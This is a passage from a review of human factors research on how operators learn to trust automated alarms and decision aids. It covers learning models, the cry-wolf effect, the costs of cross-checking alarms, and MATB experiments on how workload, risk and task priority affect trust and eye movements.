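Before the logarithm is taken, a memory four time units old has half the strength of a memory one unit old, and a memory 100 units old still has a tenth. Memories therefore fade quickly at first and then slowly. This could produce both a strong effect of the latest outcome and weak, lasting effects of older ones. The delta rule needs two learning rates to produce both. Strickland and colleagues did not include the ACT-R model in their comparison.

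In this account, unlike in the delta rules, people can learn when to trust an aid. The aid in the experiment was the arrow described earlier, which pointed to the target in 70% of trials. Participants could see how old the aid's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. The arrow was wrong if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. Participants could instead choose a human commander's arrow, which was always right but arrived five seconds late.

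Participants estimated the automated aid's reliability at 74% to 82% on average, depending on the information they had, and the simulated operators estimated it at 77% to 81%. Both ranges were above the true 70%, probably because they chose when to use the aid, and people who do that can end up judging it by the cases where it performs better. When the simulated operators picked the aid, it was right 77% to 82% of the time, close to their estimates. Participants who followed a wrong arrow to the false location saw it vanish, but those who picked the commander saw no automated arrow to judge.

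The simulation also predicts that the timing of failures affects operators' choices and their final estimate of the aid's reliability. When Lebiere and colleagues added extra failures at random, lowering the aid's reliability to about 63%, simulated operators who could see only the age of the data chose the commander in 40% of trials, up from 28%. When the same number of extra failures all fell in the first third of the trials, they chose the commander in 49%. However, their final estimate of the aid's reliability was 82%, compared with 78% after scattered failures, because the early failures had faded from memory. Lebiere and colleagues did not test this prediction on people.

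### Trust after one success or failure

These models concern beliefs about reliability. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the attitude of trust instead, asking 75 people to rate their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Participants had studied 150 pictures, and in each trial they identified which of two pictures they had seen before. They first answered alone, then saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and answered again. They then saw whether their final answer was correct. Because there were only two options, they could also tell whether the aid had been right.

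| Own first answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell about three times as much after a failure as it rose after a success. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the common view that trust is hard to build and easy to lose, but the delta rule produces the same asymmetry without any bias against failures. Someone who rates an aid at 75% and has a learning rate of 0.05 raises that rating by 1.25 points after a success and lowers it by 3.75 after a failure, because the failure is further from what they expected. These figures nearly match the changes in trials where both of the participant's own answers were right.

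If surprise alone determined how much trust changes, a failure should reduce trust more when the aid is usually right, but Yang and colleagues found no clear effect of reliability on the size of the changes. A trust rating is also not a percentage estimate, so the two may follow different rules.

Other differences in the table are unrelated to the aid's accuracy. When participants first answered correctly and the aid was wrong, they lost more trust if they switched to a wrong answer than if they kept the right one. They also gained more trust from a correct recommendation if their first answer had been wrong. Two operators could therefore see the same outputs but trust the system differently, because one had needed its help more or suffered more from its errors.

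### Sensitivity, calibration and more exposure

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability (2026)* examines how the sensitivity and calibration of people's estimates vary with their exposure to a decision aid and the salience of its errors. Sensitivity here is close to what Lee and See call resolution. Someone who estimates the reliability of three aids as 50%, 60% and 70% when it is actually 70%, 80% and 90% is fully sensitive but poorly calibrated, because each estimate is 20 points too low.

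Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues were sensitive to differences in reliability. After 40 trials, their average trust was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. People calibrate less dependably. Users of the arrow overestimated its reliability, whereas participants in the study by Onnasch and colleagues underestimated their system's reliability.

The benefit of more exposure depends on the learning rule. With a running count, the estimate keeps getting more precise, as in the interval calculations of the previous section. With a delta rule, precision eventually stops improving, and the estimate varies as much as a simple average of the last (2 − α)/α outcomes, where α is the learning rate. This is about 66 outcomes at a learning rate of 0.03 and about 5 at 0.35. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the standard deviation of the estimate settles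 near 6 percentage points at the lower rate and 21 at the higher rate.

Operators still gradually correct mistaken expectations as they see more outcomes. At a learning rate of 0.03, an operator's starting estimate loses half its influence after about 23 outcomes.

### How long a decline goes unnoticed

A system can become less reliable without any sign except a few more errors. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed their own experiment, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Participants first learned how reliable the aid was, usually over 60 trials. In the next 100 trials, they checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button once they judged that the aid had become worse.

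Each person went through 12 scenarios. The aid's reliability, measured over all its outputs, started at 75% or 90% and then fell by 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. Its errors were either false alarms or misses, and the reanalysis pools the two types.

After the aid's reliability fell by 10 points, the probability that a typical participant had pressed the button reached 50% at about trial 40, whether the aid had started at 75% or 90%. After a 5-point fall, it reached 50% between trials 60 and 80 if the aid had started at 75%, and between trials 80 and 100 if it had started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first extra errors as chance.

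Slower reporting was not worse judgement, though. Their fitted curves imply these chances that a typical participant had pressed the button by trial 100:

| Loss of reliability | Started at 75% | Started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the 75% aid, nearly a third of such participants would report a decline that had not happened. Those with the 90% aid waited longer but were better at telling real declines from chance. Their task was also easier, because five extra errors in 100 stand out more against the usual 10 than against 25.

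*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes (2024)*, an experiment with 20 people, also found that participants were poor at detecting changes in a robot's reliability. An operator who verifies only one output in three would need 240 outputs to collect 80 verified ones. A 5-point decline in reliability could take most of a shift to become noticeable if alarms were frequent, and months if they were rare.

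### Trust that stays put

People's trust in an automated aid may not follow its reliability even when they are shown the right answer. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, had 80 online participants judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, at a ratio of 51 to 49. An automated assistant made a recommendation for each image, and participants then saw the correct answer. Over 300 trials, the assistant's accuracy changed in steps of 10 percentage points, rising from 50% to 100% for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other.

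The group that began with a perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, but trust did not change detectably in either group as the assistant's reliability changed. Participants' accuracy did rise and fall with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept following its advice. The colours were so evenly balanced that participants had little else to base their answers on. The link between their accuracy and the assistant's was stronger in the group that began with a perfect assistant.

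Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues ran earlier experiments on the same kind of task, but without feedback, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. Trust fell as the aid became less reliable. It rose when the aid's reliability improved from 70% to 100%, but fell in another group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Holland and Neyedli conclude that feedback may make trust steadier without calibrating it.

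This is hard to reconcile with the vessel experiments, where estimates followed reliability, though slowly. The wording and timing of the questions may explain some of the difference. After every output, Hutchinson and colleagues asked for the probability that the next one would be right, which directs attention to the aid's record. Holland and Neyedli asked every ten trials how far participants agreed that they could trust the system. People can notice that an aid has become less accurate without changing their general attitude towards it. But feedback and a general question about trust do not always produce this result, since trust changed after single outcomes in the picture task. In *Do I Trust a Machine?*, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that users of a simulated quality-monitoring system perceived its accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to match.

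### Learning when the answer does not appear

An operator in the MATB gets no message when an alarm is false and has to check the gauges to find out. Strickland and colleagues, whose participants had only one task, suggest that operators with a high workload might stop tracking the automation and rely on their earlier estimate of its reliability, or make fewer and poorer observations.

Under the delta rule, an outcome that the operator never sees does not change the estimate. Someone who checks a third of the alarms, chosen without regard to whether they are true, would therefore learn a third as much per alarm as someone who checks them all. At a learning rate of 0.03, the starting estimate would lose half its influence after about 70 alarms, or nearly two of the 20-minute blocks in the experiment by Sato and colleagues.

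Operators might instead count every alarm they don't check as true. If 70% of alarms are true and an operator checks half of them, the operator counts the unchecked false alarms as true, and the estimate settles around 85%. Checking fewer alarms would then raise trust.

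## How do operators check alarms when they can look behind them?

An operator who hears an alarm can act on it, ignore it or first cross-check it against the raw data. A cross-check can settle whether the alarm is true, but it takes time away from other work. Some alarms cannot be cross-checked. For example, a pilot cannot check the raw data behind an in-flight icing alert, and a guard cannot see whether there is smoke around a detector in a distant building. People's responses to such alarms help show what difference access to the raw data makes.

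### Alarms that nobody can check

When many alarms turn out to be false, people respond to later ones more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, most participants responded quickly if at least 39% of the warnings were true, but slowly if only 25% were.

James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave people alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. According to *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), most participants used a kind of probability matching, responding to about the same share of alarms as were true. Only about 10% responded to every alarm when 75% were true or to none when 25% were.

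Matching sounds sensible, but it does worse than always choosing the better response. Suppose an operator gains 2 points for a correct response to an alarm and loses 2 for a wrong one, and 70% of alarms are true. Responding to all of them earns this much per alarm:

0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 points

An operator who matches responds to 70% of the alarms, but has no way to tell which ones are true. This operator is right when responding to a true alarm (0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time) or ignoring a false one (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%), which adds up to 58%:

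0.58 × 2 − 0.42 × 2 = 0.32 points

Matching loses points because every alarm the operator ignores is still 70% likely to be true. By the same reasoning, if only 30% of alarms are true, the operator should ignore them all. But the operator should respond to them all if the penalty for a miss is large enough. For example, if ignoring a true alarm loses 20 points instead of 2, responding to every alarm loses an average of 0.8 points per alarm, compared with 4.6 for ignoring every alarm.

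Manzey and colleagues tested 56 students in a simulated chemical plant, using the 2-point payoffs above. The students ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an automated detector checked containers of the finished product. The detector showed a red light if it judged a container faulty and a green light if it judged it fine, and the students decided whether to send the container for rework. In all five groups, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and raised a false alarm on 40% of good ones. The share of faulty containers ranged from 5% to 81% across the groups, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. The students practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the detector's true figures.

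By the second block, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were true. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to nearly all of them.

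The students were less flexible when the light was green, meaning no alarm. In the group with the most faulty containers, only 41% of green lights were correct, so reworking every container with a green light would have been right 59% of the time. Only two of the ten students in this group did so.

The students' responses depended more on how many alarms they thought were true than on how much they trusted the alarms. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, analysed trust ratings from what appear to be the same 56 students. Response rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the share of alarms that students thought were true, but only 0.35 with their trust in the alarms, and trust did not explain the link between belief and response. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true, lower even than when only 10% were. The students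 may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, since someone who knows that 90% of alarms are false can be fairly sure that any given alarm is false.

For alarms that operators cannot check, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response if more than half are true. If fewer are true and a miss would be dangerous, they recommend binding instructions to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots have for collision warnings. (Alarms that also show how likely a fault is are another option, which a later section covers.)

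### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could click a "check" button to see a heat image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students checked less when 90% of alarms were true, but checking was the most common response in the other four groups, even when 90% of alarms were false. Nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms. Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check most when half the alarms were true and to skip the check when nearly all were true or nearly all were false. Because students checked the less reliable alarms more often, they made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, compared with 82% when 70% were true.

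Following an alarm that is 90% likely to be true carries the same 10% chance of error as ignoring one that is 90% likely to be false. The students accepted that chance when the error would be a needless rework, but not when it would be a missed fault, although either error lost them 2 points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story made misses seem worse, or that people would generally rather err by following an alarm than by ignoring it.

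The students also checked some green lights, which meant no alarm. They checked almost none when 98% of green lights were correct, but about 40% when 93% were. Operators would probably check less often in the MATB when there is no alarm, because each green light in this study referred to a particular container and required a decision.

In the third experiment, with 60 students, a full check required two readings and took about 14 seconds. According to the paper's abstract, the earlier result did not depend on the effort of checking. However, students checked slightly fewer alarms than in the second experiment, a statistically significant difference. The drop was clearer for green lights. Checking remained the most common response to alarms unless 90% were true.

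Workload had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students again needed eight seconds for each check, but they also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They mostly followed alarms without checking when 70% or 90% were true, and mostly ignored them when 10% were true. Checking was the most common response only when 30% or 50% were true. When 93% of green lights were correct, students checked about 9% of them, compared with 40% in the second experiment.

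### When a check is worth its cost

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for when a perfectly informative check pays off. Let c be the cost of a check. Let M be the difference between acting on a true alarm and ignoring it, and F the difference between ignoring a false alarm and acting on it. Checking is the best choice when

c ÷ M < share of alarms that are true < 1 − c ÷ F

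Below this range, the operator should ignore alarms without checking, and above it, the operator should follow them without checking. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, M and F were both 4 points, because the right decision earned 2 points and the wrong one lost 2.

The points students gave up to make a check can be estimated from what they earned on their other tasks. When they could not check, students with the less reliable alarms placed about 75 orders in a 13-minute block, at 1.5 points each, so eight seconds of ordering earned about 1.15 points and 14 seconds about 2. When students also had the coolant task, they earned about 163 points per block from the two other tasks, or about 1.7 points in eight seconds.

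| Experiment | Time per check | Other tasks | Checking pays if the share of true alarms is | Checking was the most common response at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 seconds | Ordering | 29% to 71% | 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% |
| 3 | 14 seconds | Ordering | About 50% | 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% |
| 4 | 8 seconds | Ordering and coolant | 42% to 58% | 30% and 50% |

These estimates are rough because they assume that students would have worked at their usual pace in the time saved, and the coolant task involved some waiting. But the estimates suggest that students checked more than the payoffs justified, especially when most alarms were false, and that the extra task brought them closer to the best strategy.

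Manzey and colleagues concluded that students with a higher workload trusted the detector more, but they inferred this from what the students did. The rule gives a simpler explanation, which is that a busy operator gives up more by checking and so has reason to check less even if trust stays the same.

The students had also seen the detector's true figures before they began, so their checks mainly settled whether a particular alarm was true. An operator who does not know a system's reliability has another reason to check, because each result also helps them judge later alarms. Schuler's rule does not count this benefit, so it underestimates the value of early checks on an unfamiliar system.

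### Patterns across studies

Schuler also combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. For each 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct, people relied on silence without checking about 9 points more often and checked about 9 points less often.

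Once about 70% of alarms were true, people followed them unchecked more often than they checked them. For silence, the threshold was about 60%. These estimates use data on checking from only three articles for alarms and two for silence. Schuler also fitted straight lines, which cannot show the pattern Manzey and colleagues found, in which checking stayed common across most of the range and dropped only when nearly all alarms were true.

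### How strategies change with experience

People who start by checking often stop as they get used to a system. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students act as surveillance drone operators for 100 ten-second trials. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an aid reported whether any of four photographs showed a person. To check the photographs themselves, they had to switch to another screen, which hid the tracking task. The aid was correct in 70% of its alarms and 84% of its silences. The students did not know these figures, but they received feedback after each trial.

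| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed without checking | 29% | 54% |
| Silences relied on without checking | 44% | 65% |
| Time on the tracking screen | 89% | 94% |
| Average tracking score | 156 | 202 |
| Average detection score | 102 | 99 |

The students lost little accuracy in finding people and tracked much better, although some of the tracking improvement probably came from practice. As in the chemical plant, people used opposite strategies that can't be seen in the averages. By the last 25 trials, about 16 students followed more than 90% of alarms without checking, up from 4 at the start, and about as many followed fewer than 10% without checking. Schuler and Yang call the second group's strategy "extreme disuse", but their definition includes people who checked nearly every alarm before acting on it. These people were still using the aid, and they were collecting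 the most evidence about it.

In a larger experiment on the same tasks, Schuler gave 125 students one of five aids, whose alarms were true between 18% and 67% of the time. Students with the most reliable aid followed 34% of alarms without checking in the first quarter of the experiment and 54% in the last, while the share they checked fell from 65% to 44%. Students with the least reliable aid ignored 8% of alarms without checking in the first quarter and 36% in the last. The cry-wolf effect therefore returned even though students could check every alarm. Students checked most when 46% of alarms were true, which is close to the 50% at which an alarm is most uncertain.

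By Schuler's estimate, a check lost students almost 4 of the 15 points available in a trial, so checking was never worthwhile. But the estimate compares tracking scores in trials with and without a check. Students checked more in early trials, when they had practised tracking less, and those who checked often may have been worse at tracking. The real loss was therefore probably smaller.

Students also rated their trust after every trial. Average trust did not change detectably over the experiment, although checking declined. Some students' trust may have risen while others' fell, but the result is another reason not to take a drop in checking as a sign of rising trust.

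Because the students got feedback after every trial, they kept learning about the aid after they stopped checking. Without such feedback, an operator who follows every alarm without checking may discover that one was false only while responding to it, and an operator who ignores every alarm may never find out that some were true. Either operator can then keep the same strategy after the system's reliability has changed.

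### Choosing to review satellite data

Two recent experiments use a task in which people decide how much of a system's work to inspect. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. It produced two new classifications every 30 seconds. Participants could leave a classification alone or click "review" to see a visual image, a thermal image and a set of technical readings, and then agree or disagree with the system. Meanwhile, they also chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph next.

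Each participant used a different version of the system on each of four days. Two versions classified 67% of the data correctly and the other two 84%, but participants did not know these figures. They rated their trust every 45 seconds.

The share of classifications that a person reviews measures sampling more directly than dwell time does. A click on "review" shows which output the person chose to inspect, and the time on the review screen shows how long they inspected it.

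The measure still has weaknesses. The review screen also stated how confident the system was, so participants may have opened it for the explanation as well as the data. They knew that the system had information they could not see, so if the images seemed to contradict a classification, they could not be sure it was wrong. The students' checks in the chemical plant, by contrast, were always conclusive.

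Rindfuss and colleagues included the share of classifications reviewed among 680 possible predictors of trust, most of them measurements of the brain and body. Their models explained about 64% of the variation in trust ratings in trials not used to build them. This figure does not show how closely reviewing and trust are related, because each model combined hundreds of predictors. The models were also built from other trials by the same 12 people, so they might predict trust less accurately in new people.

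*An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* (Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues, 2026) used the same task with ten people, who rated their trust every 30 seconds. Trust tended to be higher with versions that were more reliable or gave explanations in more natural language, but not for everyone. It rose and fell rapidly in some trials, drifted slowly in others, and hardly changed in still others. A single rating at the end would not show these differences. Participants' pay depended on how many classifications they corrected and how accurately, so they had a reason to review even a system they trusted.

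### False alarms, misses and the other kind of response

In Meyer's account, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance, without either error affecting the other response. Schuler reviews mixed evidence for this. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly simulated missions while an automated aid monitored their gauges, and found mostly separate effects. False alarms hurt performance on the gauges, while misses hurt the other tasks, as expected if operators kept watching the gauges while the aid was silent. Schuler also cites the 2017 experiment by Chancey, Handley and colleagues as support for separate effects.

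Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave people aids that were 60% reliable and made only one kind of error, either misses or false alarms. Misses reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. People whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the tracking task than people with no aid.

One explanation is that operators notice false alarms more easily than misses. A few visible errors may make them trust the whole system less, even when it is silent. If so, false alarms would make operators check the gauges more often between alarms, and those checks can reveal misses. But false alarms are not worse than misses in every task. In a study of student pilots by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), an aid with four false alarms for every miss led to better performance than one with equal numbers of each.

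Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. When students could not check, they accepted nearly all green lights even when 90% of alarms were false. But the design could have hidden a loss of reliance, because only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the most dependable green lights.

### Does an aid below 70% do more harm than good?

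Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from about 20 studies to compare people who used imperfect diagnostic aids with people who worked unaided. Performance improved with the aid's reliability, which explained 41% of the variation. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it.

In principle, an operator could ignore a poor aid and perform as well as they would without it. The aid does harm if operators depend on it anyway, or if its errors distract them from other work.

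Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, examined the claim in the MATB, with a control group that had no alarms. Even with the system that flagged only 68.75% of faults, users and system together caught more faults than the control group did. However, these users ended up spending as much time on the gauges as people without alarms. Their tracking was the best at first, but it got worse while the other groups improved, and by the last ten minutes all the groups tracked about equally well. Onnasch and colleagues see this as partial support for a limit near 70%, since the system improved fault detection but did not free up its users' attention.

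The 68.75% was a hit rate, and there is no reason for a system that gives false alarms to become harmful at the same figure. Schuler notes that people switch from checking alarms to following them at a similar figure, near 70%. But that figure is the share of alarms that are true, and the point at which checking stops being worthwhile depends on what the operator gives up to check.

In Schuler's 125-person experiment, the two groups with the least accurate aids overall (62% and 64%) had higher total scores than the group at 70%. But those two groups also had fewer people to find, which made it easier to score points. No group worked without an aid, so the result neither supports nor refutes the threshold. The 70% figure is best treated as an average over the tasks in those early studies. Whether an aid helps depends on which errors it makes, how well people do without it and how easily they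 can check it.

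## What happens to checking and trust when another task competes for attention?

Students in the chemical plant simulation checked fewer alarms when they had an extra task, but this drop did not show whether their trust in the detector had changed. To study how load affects trust, researchers at Old Dominion University ran a series of MATB experiments that measured looking with an eye tracker and trust with questionnaires. They compared the same people on an easier and a harder version of the tracking task.

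### The reduced-sampling hypothesis

In their 2022 paper on task priority, Sato and colleagues suggested why a harder task might lower trust. Harder tracking needs more frequent and more forceful joystick corrections, so operators may prioritise it over the gauges and sample the signalling system's behaviour less. They then "will not have enough information to assess the capability of the signaling system", and they trust it less.

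Sato (2020), in *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, suggested that attentional tunnelling might be involved. This is the tendency to stay on one task for longer than it requires, despite knowing that neglecting the others is harmful. In a 1980 study by Fischer and colleagues, for example, pilots took longer to notice an obstruction on the runway when a head-up display projected flight information over their view ahead than when they read the information from a panel lower down. A few pilots with the head-up display never noticed it.

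The last step of the hypothesis needs an extra assumption, because sampling less does not by itself lower an operator's estimate of the system's performance. Sato and colleagues also wrote that students under load may misperceive that performance, but students could overestimate it as easily as underestimate it. Sato and colleagues did not ask students what share of the alarms they thought were true, so it is unknown whether load changed that belief.

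### Less looking and less trust

The hypothesis grew out of two experiments by Karpinsky and colleagues (2018). Earlier researchers had mostly inferred from people's dependence on automation that busy operators distrust it and monitor it poorly. Karpinsky and colleagues measured eye movements and trust directly. Participants did the MATB's tracking and monitoring tasks with a 70% reliable signalling system, and the experimenters varied the tracking difficulty.

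When tracking was harder, participants looked at the gauges less and trusted the system less, although its reliability had not changed. Performance-based and process-based trust fell, but purpose-based trust did not. This is consistent with people losing trust because they see less of the system's behaviour. However, participants dealt with the alarms about equally well at both levels of difficulty, so they had not simply stopped checking the gauges.

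Karpinsky and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis to test whether load changed trust, which then changed how much people looked. The analysis multiplies the effect of load on trust by the relationship between trust and looking when load is held constant. A product clearly different from zero is consistent with that sequence. Trust mediated the effect of load on looking in the first experiment but not in the second.

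This analysis assumes that trust affects looking, the reverse of the reduced-sampling hypothesis. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, also described load as reducing trust, and lower trust as then reducing attention to the gauges. A mediation analysis cannot establish this order by itself, because the same correlations could arise if looking less had lowered trust. The next section discusses this question and a pooled analysis by Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, in which people with higher performance-based trust looked at the gauges less.

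### Reading a Bayes factor

The later experiments report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are under a statistical model that includes an effect than under one that leaves it out. It tells a reader how far to revise an earlier opinion:

odds of an effect after the data = Bayes factor × odds of an effect before the data

Someone who at first thinks an effect is as likely to exist as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. A Bayes factor of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and a factor of 10 raises the probability to about 91%. A factor below 1 is evidence against the effect, so a factor of 1/4 lowers the probability to 20%.

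The Old Dominion researchers describe these values with labels from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A factor between 3 and 10 is "substantial" evidence, one between 10 and 30 is "strong" and one above 100 is "decisive". Values between 1/3 and 3 are "not worth more than a bare mention". The label "substantial" is generous, because a factor of 3 leaves a reader who started out neutral with a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

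Unlike a conventional significance test, a Bayes factor can support the absence of an effect. A non-significant result might mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find it. A Bayes factor of 1/10 favours no effect, while a factor near 1 means that the data are uninformative.

### When poor performance has a price

Participants in the experiments by Karpinsky and colleagues faced no consequences for neglecting the gauges. They may have looked less under load because they had no reason to care about missing a fault. In their 2019 paper, Sato and colleagues therefore reused the design but told half of their 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The researchers never carried out this threat, but they expected load to lower trust less in the threatened group.

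As intended, the threatened group rated the risk higher after the practice session, averaging 44.36 on a scale from 5 to 60, compared with 30.02 for the other group. All participants knew that the signalling system was imperfect, but not how often it erred.

Each participant then completed two 20-minute blocks without the fuel task, one with easier tracking and one with harder tracking. The force that pushed the circle off centre varied at 0.06 Hz in the easier block and 0.12 Hz in the harder one. In each block, the system gave 14 true alarms and 6 false ones, and participants rated their trust halfway through, after about ten alarms. Even someone who checks all ten alarms can't estimate the system's reliability precisely from so few.

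Eye-tracker problems excluded two people, which left 19 in each group. Their average scores for performance-based trust, on a scale from 5 to 60, were as follows:

| Group | Easier tracking | Harder tracking | Change | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 46.31 | 42.84 | −3.47 | 0.75 |
| High risk | 45.21 | 48.47 | +3.26 | 1.88 |

Load lowered trust in the low-risk group, as in the experiments by Karpinsky and colleagues, but raised it in the high-risk group. The Bayes factor for this difference between the groups was 4.6, which gives a probability of 82% if a difference and no difference were equally likely beforehand. The evidence within each group was much weaker, slightly favouring no change in the low-risk group and barely favouring a rise in the high-risk group. It is therefore fairly likely that risk altered the effect of load, but uncertain whether load lowered trust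 under low risk, raised it under high risk or did both.

Averaged over the two groups, trust was 45.8 with easier tracking and 45.7 with harder tracking, and a Bayes factor of 1/4.11 favours no overall effect of tracking difficulty. Process-based trust showed a similar pattern, but the evidence was weaker. Purpose-based trust showed no clear effects.

In their 2022 paper, Sato and colleagues described this result backwards, writing that load lowers performance-based trust only when operators perceive high risk. In the original data, trust fell under load only in the group without the threat.

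Participants may not have found the harder tracking more demanding. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about demands such as time pressure and effort, with totals from 6 to 126. Ratings averaged 49.8 for easier tracking and 51.7 for harder tracking, and the Bayes factor of 1/3.31 favours no difference. Sato and colleagues suggest that the larger corrections may have placed more demand on participants' hand movements than on their attention.

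The eye-tracking data did not show a clear difference in how long participants looked at the gauges either. But when tracking was harder, a larger share of their eye movements went from the gauges back to the tracking window (0.46, compared with 0.41). Participants responded to true alarms about equally fast at both difficulty levels. They made errors on 26% of true alarms with harder tracking and 19% with easier tracking, but this difference was also inconclusive.

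This experiment is therefore a weak test of reduced sampling. If load hardly changed what participants saw, the hypothesis gives no reason to expect their trust to change. But trust appears to have moved in opposite directions in the two groups without any clear change in looking, so something other than the amount of sampling must also affect it. Sato and colleagues suggest that people may show more trust in a system when failure has consequences for them. (Risk in driving comes up in a later section.)

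### Telling people which task comes first

If operators under load lose trust because they put tracking first, an experimenter should be able to alter the effect by setting their priorities. Earlier attempts had mixed results. Several researchers told participants to put tracking first or to treat all tasks equally, but this made little difference to their behaviour. One such finding led Wickens and colleagues to remove priority from their Strategic Task Overload Management model, which predicts when a busy person will switch to another task. The revised model used only how interesting, noticeable and difficult each task was, and it explained 95% of the variation in how attractive it was to switch to each task.

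A method that Gopher and colleagues used in 1982 had worked better. They gave participants continuous feedback on their tracking and a line on the display marking their target performance. Sato and colleagues reasoned that participants in the later studies had received only a verbal instruction and could not tell whether they were following it. Sato and colleagues therefore gave each student a numerical target.

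#### How the experiment set priorities

After practising each task separately, students spent three minutes on tracking, monitoring and fuel management together. The computer measured each student's tracking error, or how far the circle strayed from the centre. One group received a target one standard deviation worse than their own practice average, so they could let the circle drift, while the other group's target was one standard deviation better.

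The paper calls these the "equal priority" and "tracking priority" conditions and describes them as priority levels of 30% and 70%. Both descriptions are a little misleading. The first group's target was to track worse than usual, which is not the same as giving all tasks equal weight, so "relaxed tracking" and "strict tracking" would be better names. The targets were also further apart than the percentages suggest, because one standard deviation either side of the mean on a bell curve corresponds to the 16th and 84th percentiles.

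The targets affected how well students tracked, with an average error of 41.28 in the relaxed group and 28.84 in the strict group. But students did not stay close to their targets. The strict group beat its target when tracking was easier and fell well short when it was harder, while the relaxed group tracked much better than required when it was easier. Students had practised with a disturbance of 0.09 Hz, between the two experimental levels, so the same target was easy to reach in one block and difficult in the other.

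Forty students took part, and the analysis included 34, with 17 in each group. Of the six excluded, three had eye-tracker problems, one felt sick and two responded correctly to fewer than half of the monitoring events. Excluding students like the last two is common, but reduced sampling should be easiest to see in students who neglect the gauges.

#### What load did to looking

The same change in the joystick task had a clearer effect here than in the risk experiment. Average workload ratings rose from 66 to 77 (Bayes factor 376). The fuel task may explain the difference, because students with three tasks had less attention to spare when one became harder.

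The table shows the share of time students spent looking at each part of the display. Each load column gives the average across both groups, and each priority column gives the average across both levels of difficulty.

| Display | Easier tracking | Harder tracking | Relaxed group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Gauges and warning light | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
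| Fuel | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

When tracking was harder, students looked at the monitoring display for about 24 seconds less in a 20-minute block (132 seconds instead of 156). This drop is fairly certain, with a Bayes factor of 15, but it is small, at 0.6 seconds for each of the 40 alarms. Most of the extra time students spent on tracking came from the fuel task, although their fuel levels did not get worse.

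Students also still handled most alarms correctly. They made errors on 9% of true alarms with harder tracking and 6% with easier tracking, a difference of less than one alarm per block. Since a correct response included clicking on the faulty gauge, students must have looked at the gauges after most true alarms at either difficulty. Their first click came about half a second later when tracking was harder (3.34 seconds compared with 2.83 for true alarms).

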